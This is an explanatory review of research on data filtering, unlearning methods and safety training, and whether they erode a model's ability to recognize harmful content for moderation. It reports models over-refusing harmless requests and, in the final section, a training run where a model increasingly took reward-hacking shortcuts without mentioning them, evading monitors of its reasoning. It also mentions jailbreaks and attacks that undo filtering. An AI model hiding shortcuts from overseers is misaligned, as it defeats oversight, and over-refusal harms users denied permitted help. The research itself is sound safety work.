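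The success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* seems to conflict with *Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan experiment, in which models became safer after training on more text about harm. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering can durably suppress knowledge but not propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to carry out harmful requests. Knowledge consists of precise facts that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents, whereas a propensity is a general way of responding that doesn't depend on particular facts.

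They tested the second half of this hypothesis on two chat models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove harmful text. They tried to make both comply with harmful requests. After further training on 3,900 examples of compliance, the filtered model resisted only slightly better than the ordinary one. When they instead put such examples in the prompt, the filtered model was much more vulnerable.

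A prompt may work so well here because a few examples can show a model how to comply, but they can supply only the facts they contain. Evidence from training on harmless data also supports this hypothesis. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on Wikipedia text, the models did not regain biothreat knowledge, because the articles did not contain the missing facts. But in *Safety Pretraining*, training on harmless mathematics problems was enough to weaken refusals.

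Image generators show a similar pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) tested a model trained only on web images that had passed a safety filter and found that 23.1% of its outputs were still unsafe. The paper attributes this mainly to the model's ability to combine harmless elements into unsafe images. Further training on only safe images made models produce more unsafe ones. Similarly, a language model can use ordinary words to build an insult it has never read.

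The hypothesis allows for filtering to affect propensities. Filtering reduced toxic generation in the C4 experiments and misaligned choices in those of Tice and colleagues. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small training set, and social bias in the resulting models fell significantly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic text itself mattered. The hypothesis is about how well such improvements survive attempts to undo them, which none of these results shows.

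Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering out scientific knowledge seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for narrower topics. A narrow topic shares more of its vocabulary and basic facts with the text that remains, so a model may be able to work out what the filter removed. They also cite a study that found one filter ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI had filtered that model's training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Developers publish so little about their filters that outsiders can't easily tell why some work and others fail.

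The comparison behind the hypothesis is also uneven. The biothreat models had 6.9 billion parameters and no refusal training, and researchers tested their knowledge. The models from *Safety Pretraining* had 1.7 billion parameters and had learned to refuse, and researchers tested whether they complied. Any of these differences could explain part of the result. A fairer experiment would start with two copies of the same training data, remove scientific text from one and a similar amount of toxic text from the other, then apply the same attacks to the models trained on each.

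Even if the hypothesis is right, it predicts how long suppression lasts, not how well a model recognizes the removed material. Recognition seems to depend more on whether that material has its own vocabulary. "Cosmopolitan" has a specific meaning in an antisemitic post, but the word is so common that a filtered model would have no basis for flagging it. The same problem arises for technical knowledge in computer security, which Casper and colleagues list among the open questions because attackers and defenders need closely related skills. Attackers and defenders also use many of the same terms, so a model that only recognized the subject could not tell an administrator testing a network from someone breaking into it.

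## What can a model still say about a subject it has been made to unlearn?

After unlearning, a model may answer questions about the erased subject with gibberish, with fluent text about something else, or with a refusal. It often does worse on related subjects too. Little is known about whether it can still recognize a dangerous request, because the usual tests measure what a model knows and how well it writes, but not recognition.

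### Scrambling the activations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge. RMU needs a forget set, here biology papers and computer security passages from GitHub, and a retain set, here Wikipedia articles. The researchers choose a layer of the model, draw one random vector u of length 1, and train the model to minimize

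L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖a′ − c·u‖² over the tokens of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖a′ − a‖² over the tokens of the retain set

where a is the original model's activation at the chosen layer and a′ is the activation of the model in training. The double bars stand for length, so each term is a squared distance. The first part pushes all forget-set activations toward the same point, c·u, and a large c puts that point far from the model's normal activations. The second part holds retain-set activations where they were. The number α sets the balance between the two.

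In a made-up example with two numbers per activation, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target cu is (6, 8). A passage about anthrax starts at (2, 1), one about smallpox at (1, 2) and one about football at (0, 1). If training worked perfectly, the anthrax and smallpox passages would both move to (6, 8), and the football passage would stay at (0, 1). The later layers have never processed activations as large as (6, 8), so they can make little use of them.

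At this layer, no classifier could then tell anthrax from smallpox, but telling either from football would be easier than before, because the distance between anthrax and football has grown from 2 to about 9. RMU should therefore make topics within the erased field indistinguishable from each other while leaving the field itself recognizable, at least in the activations.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, found this pattern in a real model. They compared the activations of the chat model Zephyr-7B before and after RMU on a handful of hazardous prompts. The activations began to differ sharply at the layer that RMU targets, where their length jumped. They describe the unlearned model as adding a large "junk" vector in hazardous contexts and otherwise doing nothing. The model must still detect those contexts to add the vector, just as ToxEdit needed a detector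 to know when to use its edited weights. But RMU trained this detector on biology papers and Wikipedia, so it may respond to technical biology in general rather than to danger.

### Gibberish and damage to neighboring subjects

On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.33 to 7.10 out of 10.

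The model's answers about the erased subject were much worse than these scores suggest. MT-Bench tests general conversation, so it can miss a collapse confined to one subject. Arditi and Chughtai asked both models to name a mutation that makes influenza resistant to the antiviral drug oseltamivir, which a doctor might well want to know. The original model named one, but the RMU model wrote "The" twice, followed by blank lines. When they asked about a processor feature and its effect on software exploits, the RMU model produced disconnected words.

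The damage also spread to subjects the researchers wanted the model to keep. Li, Pan and colleagues report that RMU greatly lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, but largely preserved it on college biology and college computer science. Virology and computer security are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects, so the average hardly changed.

This loss matters for recognition and discussion because a moderator needs introductory knowledge to understand what a request is about. Li, Pan and colleagues had sorted knowledge by how hazardous it was, and their example of harmless computer security knowledge was this kind of introductory fact, that ransomware is a type of malware. They don't report whether the model lost that fact.

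The WMDP Benchmark traces the damage partly to the retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia articles and so didn't show the model where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and computer security texts to show that boundary, but RMU worked better with unrelated text. Texts close to the erased subject could reteach the model what it was supposed to forget.

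### Erasing a subject without losing fluency

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, wanted erased models to write normally. They judge erasure by three main criteria:

- Innocence means that the model no longer has the knowledge. They measure it with multiple-choice questions and with probes.
- Specificity means that the model keeps its other abilities, as measured by MMLU and MT-Bench.
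- Seamlessness means that the model writes fluently even when a user asks about the erased subject. They have a second model compute the perplexity of the answers, a measure of how hard the text is to predict. Lower is better.

Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses the model's own ability to tell expert writing from novice writing. It gives the model a passage about bioweapons with two different introductions, one attributing the text to an expert and the other to a novice. It then compares the model's predictions for the next token and sets a new target:

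P_target(x) ∝ P(x) × [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)]^η

where x is a possible next token, P(x) is its original probability and η is the strength of the erasure.

Suppose the original model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague word 0.4. With the novice introduction, these become 0.4 and 0.6, and with the expert introduction, 0.8 and 0.2. If η is 1, the technical term gets a weight of 0.6 × (0.4/0.8) = 0.3 and the vague word gets 0.4 × (0.6/0.2) = 1.2. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.5, gives new probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

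Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500, which gives almost all the probability to the token with the highest ratio of novice probability to expert probability. That token isn't necessarily the one a novice would be most likely to write, which may help explain why some of ELM's answers are so odd.

An erasure term trains the model to match the target on the forget set, and a retention term trains it to match its original predictions on other text. For smaller models, a fluency term also trains them on whole passages generated from the target probabilities. The researchers removed each of the three terms in turn on Zephyr-7B. The table includes the original model and RMU for comparison.

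| Version | WMDP biology | MMLU | Perplexity on erased subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| Full ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 11.0 |
| ELM without erasure term | 64.8% | 58.0% | 2.7 |
| ELM without retention term | 24.3% | 23.6% | 22.0 |
| ELM without fluency term | 27.6% | 55.7% | 29.8 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |

Without the fluency term, the model unlearned the subject but produced gibberish about it, as the RMU model did. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, stayed fluent without this term.

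Perplexity is an imperfect measure of fluency because repetitive text is easy to predict. One variant of ELM used random targets for both erasure and fluency. Its perplexity was 9.5, better than full ELM's, but its sample answer just repeated one nonsense word.

ELM's own sample answers are more fluent but not very informative. When asked how a genetic difference between two virus families affects vaccine development, the model wrote, "This sounds too dangerous to pursue." When asked a dangerous question, how to make influenza more virulent, its answer requested a different topic, preferably something fun, and didn't mention danger. Two samples can't establish a pattern, but they show that a model's warning after unlearning needn't reflect any judgment of the request.

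Such a warning could come from the training method. For the fluency term, the researchers added a line to each prompt saying, in various wordings, that the concept was harmful and that it was time for a more enjoyable topic. They then trained the model to write what came next. The model could learn to associate the whole subject with danger and a change of topic without learning which questions were dangerous.

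### Sparing similar subjects

Newer methods try to make smaller, more precise changes. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces PISCES, which edits the weights directly instead of training the model on a forget set. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split weight vectors into features, then finds the features that promote words related to a concept, such as Harry Potter or guns, and reverses them.

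They then asked open questions about the erased concept and about similar ones. On similar concepts, Gemma-2-2B kept 84.1% of its original accuracy after PISCES, 77.2% after RMU and 53.9% after ELM. All three methods removed most of its knowledge of the erased concept, leaving 14.3% of the original accuracy after PISCES, 21.8% after RMU and 15.0% after ELM.

Gandikota and colleagues had found the opposite order for the two older methods, with ELM doing less damage than RMU to related MMLU subjects. The studies differed in their models, erased subjects and types of question. The type of question could matter a good deal, because a model can pick the right answer from a list without being able to write it.

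*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) tests both kinds of question. Its method, EMBER, edits embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer. EMBER removes features related to the concept from the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary. Developers can combine it with other methods, such as CRISP, which trains the model to suppress sparse autoencoder features that are active on the target text.

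The researchers erased 18 concepts, including World War II and cannabis, one at a time. The table gives Gemma-2-2B's accuracy in percent. The first row is a control in which they only added random noise to the embeddings that EMBER edits, so it roughly shows how a lightly altered model performs.

| Method | Erased subject, multiple choice | Erased subject, open questions | Similar subjects, multiple choice | Similar subjects, open questions |
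|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 62.2 | 30.7 | 87.6 | 78.4 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 7.3 | 72.4 | 46.0 |
| RMU and EMBER | 29.9 | 12.0 | 80.8 | 63.8 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 2.1 | 70.9 | 41.9 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 29.2 | 10.1 | 82.0 | 69.1 |

RMU and CRISP damaged models' open-ended answers about subjects similar to the erased one much more than their multiple-choice answers. Multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU can therefore understate how much of its ability to discuss those subjects an unlearned model has lost. EMBER recovered much of that loss, but the models also answered slightly more of the open-ended questions about the erased subject.

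Suslik and colleagues say that multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognize content about the concept, and that open questions test whether it can produce that content. After RMU, Gemma answered 43.4% of multiple-choice questions correctly, well above guessing, but only 7.3% of open ones, so it could still identify some facts that it could no longer write. RMU reduced Llama-3.1-8B to 22.8% on multiple choice, slightly below guessing, so the gap depends on the model. Picking a true fact about cannabis from four options is also different from judging whether a request is dangerous.

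*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods that lower WMDP scores but does not separate out neighboring subjects. On Qwen2.5-3B, general accuracy was between 57.5% and 58.9% for all five. Such an average can hide a loss in virology, as RMU's MMLU score did.

### Unlearning that produces refusals

A developer can also influence what the model does instead of answering. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen et al., 2026) tests a variant of RMU that shifts forget-set activations along a chosen concept direction instead of toward a random point. Using a refusal direction lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on WMDP from 58.7% to 31.8%, but lowered its MMLU score only from 63.8% to 62.5%.

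But the model now refused all the harmless instructions in the test, compared with 3.8% before. Neither multiple-choice benchmark revealed this, because a model can pick an answer and still refuse to write one. When unlearning used a random direction instead, the model refused only 4.8% of the harmless instructions, so unlearning alone didn't cause the problem. The effect was weaker in Zephyr-7B, which refused 37.5%.

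### Four answers to a question about anthrax

Suppose a developer has erased a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens, and a farmer asks it, "A cow on my farm may have died of anthrax. Can I move the body?" The answers below are invented, but the second and third resemble the sample answers from RMU and ELM.

| Model | Answer | What the farmer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | "No. Anthrax can infect people. Keep everyone away and call a vet." | There is a danger, and what to do about it |
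| RMU model | "The, that is a The" | The model isn't working |
| Fluent erased model | "Cows are wonderful animals! Let's talk about something more fun." | Nothing about the danger |
| Refusing model | "I can't help with questions about anthrax." | The topic is sensitive, but not why |

The fluent answer could be the most harmful of the four because it sounds cheerful and gives no sign that anything is missing. Gandikota and colleagues describe the ideal erased model as one that behaves as if it had never encountered the concept. Such a model couldn't warn the farmer. An answer like "I don't have reliable information about anthrax, so please call a vet" would be just as fluent and much safer. To give it, the model has to recognize that the question is about a subject it was made to unlearn.

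A moderator who reads the conversation later might learn more than the farmer. If the moderator knows that the developer used RMU, gibberish suggests that the question involved the erased subject. A refusal suggests the same, unless the model refuses everything. But the moderator can't use either response to tell the farmer from someone who asks how to spread anthrax, because the model could respond to both in the same way. Of the four responses, only the intact model's shows that the model understood the question as a request for safety advice.

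An RMU model may also fail when asked whether a pasted request is dangerous, because the text could trigger the scrambling, much as it could trigger ToxEdit's detector.

### Does the model still recognize a dangerous request?

The standard benchmarks don't measure whether a model can still recognize and discuss a subject it has been made to unlearn. WMDP and MMLU test knowledge, while MT-Bench and perplexity measure writing quality. A model could fail every WMDP question and still recognize that a request to make a virus more contagious is dangerous, as most people without training in biology would. It could also lose that ability without any change in its scores on these benchmarks.

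The closest thing to a recognition test is *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a small project from a course run by BlueDot Impact. It measured how often versions of Llama-3-8B refused harmful requests after various unlearning methods had removed biology knowledge. The original model refused 98% of them. A version unlearned with a method called IDK-AP refused none. The RMU version refused less often than the original, but a modified form of RMU left the rate at 98%. Some other versions wrote such incoherent text that their refusal rates meant little.

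These requests came from a general set of harmful instructions, so the results don't show how the models would respond to dangerous biology questions. A model may also recognize the danger and comply anyway. Still, a developer who uses unlearning to make a model safer should want to know whether it has stopped refusing requests for malware or fraud.

Unlearning can also disrupt classification on unrelated subjects. Dang and colleagues tested whether their unlearned models could label sentences as positive or negative. After unlearning with a random direction, one version of Mistral-7B gave neither label for 93.2% of the positive sentences, although the original model had always given one. Another version, tested on negative sentences, gave neither label for only 0.5% of them. The failure may therefore have been specific to one training run, but a moderation system that relied on this version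 for a yes or no would have stopped working.

No published study seems to have tested whether unlearned models can sort dangerous from harmless requests within the erased field and explain their decisions. Such a study would be fairly easy to run, because several of the unlearned models are public. It would need harmless questions, such as the vaccine question, that are as technical as the dangerous ones, so that a model couldn't succeed by flagging every mention of a virus.

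### Hidden knowledge

A model may keep some ability to recognize danger even if its answers no longer show it, because unlearning often hides knowledge instead of deleting it. When Arditi and Chughtai removed the junk vector from the RMU model, it became coherent again and regained a substantial part of its hazardous knowledge. It was still unreliable, and its answer to the influenza question was now that no such mutation was known. Li, Li and colleagues argue that unlearning often activates parts of the model that suppress its answers and leaves the original knowledge in place. Dang and colleagues accept that their own methods may only mask the model's knowledge.

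After RMU, linear probes trained to pick the right answers to WMDP questions did only slightly better than guessing, so Li, Pan and colleagues concluded that RMU does more than mask knowledge. But this result doesn't show that the model could no longer distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones, because the probes were only linear and had to find the correct answer among four.

Benchmarks can also overstate how much knowledge comes back. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fewer than half of the recovered correct answers in a small sample came with reasoning that supported them.

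A platform that builds its own classifier could still use some of this hidden knowledge. RMU changes the weights of only three layers, so the activations before those layers are the same as in the original model for the same text. A probe that reads them would work as well as it did before unlearning, although early layers may represent danger less clearly than later ones. EMBER changes token embeddings before the first layer, so the edited tokens have no unchanged activations for a probe to read.

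## Does training a model not to produce harmful text weaken its judgment of what is harmful?

Alignment training seems to leave most of a model's internal judgment of harm in place, and mainly changes how the model acts on it. The model can still become less useful to a moderator, because it may refuse to label a hateful post, or call a harmless one hateful, even though its activations separate the two as well as before.

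### How GPT-2 learned to avoid toxic words

An early case study traced the effect of alignment training inside GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, first looked for the parts of the model that promote toxic words. One component of each layer adds up 4,096 vectors:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = g(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the activation, vᵢ is a vector that makes certain words more likely, and kᵢ is a vector that determines how strongly the layer uses vᵢ. The function g is close to zero when x · kᵢ is negative.

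The researchers trained a linear probe on many labelled comments, and it identified toxicity in new comments with 94% accuracy. They then searched for the vectors vᵢ closest in direction to the probe. Some promoted swear words and others insults such as "idiots". Subtracting a single toxic vector from the final activations lowered the model's average Perspective toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector contributed to toxic output.

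Next came DPO, the alignment method that also appeared in the 4chan experiment. The researchers generated 24,576 pairs of continuations, one clean (y⁺) and one toxic (y⁻), and trained the model to minimize

L = −log σ(β log[p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − β log[p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)])

where p is the probability from the model in training, p₀ the probability from the original model, β a constant, and σ the same function as in a linear probe. The loss falls as the clean continuation becomes more likely relative to the toxic one. To achieve that, the model has to treat toxic and clean text differently, so this kind of training gives it no reason to lose the distinction.

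DPO lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 with little damage to fluency. Given the word "Holy", the original model continued with a swear word, while the trained model continued with "cow". But the toxic vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

The model had instead learned to avoid using the toxic vectors. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the vectors' coefficients mᵢ dropped because the activations had shifted away from the region where x · kᵢ is positive. For example, suppose k is (1, 0) and an abusive prompt produces the activation (2, 1). Then x · k is 2, and the layer adds about twice the toxic vector. If earlier layers shift the activation to (−1, 1), x · k is −1 and the layer adds almost none of it.

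This shift came from tiny changes to many vectors in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues suspect the changes stay small because alignment methods penalize a model for moving far from the original. They also confirmed that the toxic vectors still worked by making a small alteration that let the vectors act again, which brought toxicity back to 0.458.

The researchers didn't test whether the model could still recognize toxic text after DPO. If the shift were the same for all texts, as with constant steering, a newly trained probe should still work. But they measured the shift only on prompts that provoke toxic text. If harmless texts moved by a different amount, the gap between toxic and harmless texts could have narrowed or widened.

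### Harmfulness and refusal in different places

Chat models learn to refuse as well as to avoid toxic words. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found different directions for harmfulness and refusal. Earlier research had found a single direction that controls refusal, and researchers often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

A chat system adds markers after a user's request to show where the turn ends. Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes those markers. At each position they located two clusters, one of harmful requests that the model refused and one of harmless requests that it answered. They checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to, meaning harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused.

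| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Refusing a harmless request | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The model's activations at the end of the request reflected whether the request was harmful, while those a few tokens later reflected whether the model was about to refuse. So a model that wrongly refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon may have correctly represented the request as harmless just before refusing.

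The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centers of the harmful and harmless clusters at the earlier position. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Steering harmless requests along either direction made models refuse them, so refusals alone could not show that the directions did different things.

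### Asking the model for a verdict

To separate the two directions, the researchers designed the reply inversion task. They followed a request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that considers the request harmful must now reply with a word that normally signals agreement, and one that considers it harmless must reply with a word that normally signals refusal. The slides for the study give these examples:

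| The user wants to make | Without steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Steering toward refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (steered toward harmless) | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed the model's verdict in both cases. Steering toward refusal did not change its verdict on the cake request and generally did not change its verdicts on other harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction triggers refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm.

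The bomb example complicates that conclusion, because steering toward refusal changed a correct "Certainly" to an incorrect "No". The researchers' explanation is that this direction makes the model produce words that mean refusal. If so, the cake example is weak evidence that the judgment survived, because the model already answered "No" and a push toward "No" would have no visible effect. The results still show that the two directions differ, since only one of them made the model call a cake harmful. Asking the model to answer with neutral labels such as A and B would better test whether refusal steering changes its judgment.

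The wording of the question also matters in practice. If a moderator asks "Is this harmful?", a model with a strong tendency to refuse could answer "No" to decline the request, and the moderator could take that to mean the post is fine.

It also matters which of the two signals a developer suppresses. To reduce unnecessary refusals, a developer could train the model to refuse less readily while preserving its representation of harm, which a moderator or detector could still use. Weakening that representation might also reduce refusals, but a moderator relying on it would then classify dangerous requests as safe. Conversely, a developer who tries to make a model more cautious by strengthening its representation of harm indiscriminately could make it refuse to help with cakes and label them as dangerous.

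### A detector inside the model

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It classifies a request by which cluster its activation is closer to, whether or not the model refuses. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter guard model, on harmful requests that a chat model had failed to refuse.

Latent Guard performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better across several kinds of attack. The largest reported difference was on requests that used persuasion and that the chat model Qwen2 had complied with. Using Qwen2's activations, Latent Guard identified 75% of these requests as harmful, while Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%.

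All the persuasion prompts were harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the chat models had wrongly refused, which suggests it wasn't just flagging more prompts. Its advantage may be smaller on ordinary requests than on prompts selected because they had fooled a model.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to accept harmful requests and found that the models' internal judgment of harm hardly changed. Although this is the reverse of safety training, it also supports the view that how readily a model complies can change a great deal while its representation of harm stays much the same. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes a later detector of this kind, SIREN, which generalized better to unfamiliar tests than guard models that write out their verdicts.

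### When the internal judgment fails

Later work has found limits to this separation. *HARC* (2026) found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal, while others suppress the harmfulness signal itself. In the second case, the model fails to recognize the request as harmful, and a detector that reads only the request would probably miss it too. The models did recognize harmful content while writing it, so a detector that also reads the activations during the answer could catch some of these failures.

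The paper's remedy, also called HARC, is fine-tuning that links the harmfulness and refusal directions so that a model refuses what it recognizes as harmful. The paper reports that this made models more robust without increasing unnecessary refusals. But a model trained this way might refuse to label hateful posts. ToxEdit's detector poses the same risk when a moderator pastes in a post.

Another caution is that many claims about internal judgment rely on probes, which can score highly even when their labels are meaningless. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examines political censorship in open-weight models, mostly from Chinese developers. A probe separated 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched controls with 100% accuracy in all nine models, but it also reached 100% when Frank shuffled the labels. With 48 prompts and about 4,000 numbers per activation, a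 linear classifier can fit almost any division of the prompts.

Testing the probe on unseen prompts was more informative. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. With the real labels, a probe trained on five sensitive topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, identified the sixth with an average accuracy of 94% to 100%, depending on the model. Frank chose the best layer for each model after seeing the results, which slightly inflates the figures, but most models did nearly as well across a range of middle and later layers. Latent Guard's result on persuasion prompts passes a similar test, since the plain requests that defined its clusters looked quite different from those prompts.

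### Unwilling or unable?

The models in Frank's study recognized the same topics but behaved differently. When asked in Chinese about Tiananmen Square, one produced propaganda, one answered factually, one made things up and one avoided the question. Frank therefore distinguishes detecting a concept from routing, the learned process that determines what a model does after detecting it.

When Frank disabled the censorship in four models, three gave accurate answers, so they had still contained the facts while censored. The fourth made up incorrect historical events in 72% of its answers, apparently because it stored factual knowledge and the censorship in overlapping directions. Whether suppression reduces a model's knowledge can therefore depend on how that model stores the two.

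*The Alignment Veto* (2025) looked for the same distinction in cultural knowledge. Across 26 models, alignment training increased refusals of sensitive questions, but the answers models did give were no less accurate. Average accuracy scores on those questions were 0.476 for models without alignment training and 0.658 for fully trained chat models. The paper describes this as gating knowledge rather than erasing it.

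Accuracy on answered questions can hide a loss, or rise when the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 sensitive questions right. If it starts refusing 30 of them, including 20 that it would have got wrong, it gets 50 of the remaining 70 right, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 71%. Chat models are also better than models without chat training at understanding what a question asks for, which could offset some loss of knowledge. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large general loss than against a small one.

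Safety training can reduce a model's abilities as well as its willingness to answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to refuse harmful requests directly. The training made the model safer but seriously weakened its reasoning. In one example, a user asked for the Spanish translation of a swear word. The model's entire reasoning was "I should not answer this question!", and it then answered that many cultures consider the word offensive.

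The model clearly recognized the swear word and could say something about why people object to it, but it would not help a moderator working on Spanish posts. The training could do more harm in subtler cases. To decide whether "the cosmopolitan experiment" is antisemitic, a model may need to consider several meanings, and training it to replace that reasoning with a fixed sentence could harm recognition itself. The paper tested only supervised fine-tuning and notes that reinforcement learning might have a different effect.

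### Aligned models as content moderators

A safety-trained model asked to label hate speech can fail by refusing to give a label, by flagging harmless posts, or by missing hateful ones. These failures need different remedies, but researchers can easily conflate them by using a single score.

In a made-up example, a model labels 100 posts, 50 of them hateful. Before safety training, it catches 40 hateful posts and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. Afterwards, it refuses to label 20 of the hateful posts. On the other 80 posts it is as accurate as before, so it catches 24 of the 30 remaining hateful posts and still wrongly flags 10 harmless ones. Its F1 score now depends on how the researcher counts the refusals.

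| Situation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After, counting refusals as "not hateful" | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| After, leaving out refused posts | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| After, counting refusals as "hateful" | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Depending on how refusals are counted, the same model looks much worse, slightly worse or better than before, although its judgment of the posts it labels has not changed. Counting refusals as flags works well here only because the model refused only hateful posts. If it also refused harmless posts that quote slurs or describe discrimination, the result in the last row would be much worse. A fair report would give separate refusal rates for hateful and harmless posts.

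Some safety-trained models refuse harmless text often enough to matter. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared safety-trained and unaligned versions of four models on XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. In English, the safety-trained Gemma-3-27B refused 15% of requests and its unaligned version 1%. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 7% and 8%, so safety training does not always increase refusals. The gap between the two Gemma versions also varied by language. It was 21 percentage points in Thai and 11 in Korean. The models were responding to requests for help rather than labeling posts, but a platform that moderates in several languages has reason to check each language.

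Models that do give a label can also be oversensitive. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's test, and the AI judges in Frank's study found political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did. If the only problem is that a model's threshold is too low, a platform can correct it with a few hundred labelled examples. Missed dogwhistles are harder to correct, because if a model scores "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment" as less harmful than an ordinary complaint about traffic, no sensible threshold will catch it.

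A model that relies on offensive words to detect hate speech will flag a reclaimed slur and pass a coded insult. Safety training might encourage this reliance. Kim and Kim found that single words such as "shoot" can come to trigger stock refusals, and something similar could happen with slurs. But safety training also shows a model many examples of what people consider harmful, which should help it recognize open abuse. It could therefore make hate speech labels more accurate for some kinds of post and less accurate for others.

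*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that language models generalize well as toxicity detectors but are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right. The survey adds that these detectors often rely on assumptions about safety learned during alignment, and so behave inconsistently where local norms differ. A word that one community treats as a slur may be ordinary dialect in another. In that case, alignment has given the model a standard of harm that doesn't fit the posts it is judging, which is a different problem from losing the ability to recognize harm.

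*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that wording typical of refusals can change even a dedicated guard model's verdict on an answer from harmful to harmless. Some of the guards also labeled separately whether the answer was a refusal, and in many cases that label stayed the same when the verdict changed, so the guards were not simply mistaking harmful answers for refusals. They seem to have learned that refusal wording usually accompanies safe text, a shortcut that works on typical training examples.

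Comparing versions of one model saved at successive stages of training is a cleaner way to isolate the effect of safety training than comparing a cautious model with a permissive one from another developer. Those two models would also differ in size, data and age. *The Alignment Veto* compared versions of OLMo-32B in this way and found that refusals rose while the accuracy of the remaining answers did not fall. The same versions could be tested on labeling open, implicit and reclaimed uses of hateful language. A probe on each version would show whether any lost accuracy reflected a change in the activations or only in the answers.

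### Training that acts on a model's written reasoning

Training can also change what a model reveals about its judgment. To estimate this effect, an analysis Google published in October 2026 looked at reward hacks in an existing small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem.

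Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Meanwhile, its use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the run by its reasoning would have thought the model had clearly improved.

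If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260 for example, the number the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. The number it did mention would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model to leave more of them unmentioned.

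The run was not part of any production model, and it concerned the model's own conduct, not its judgment of other people's text. But Frank found a similar change in censorship. Across three generations of one model family, the refusal rate for politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero while the answers moved closer to the government's position, so counting only refusals would have made censorship appear to vanish.

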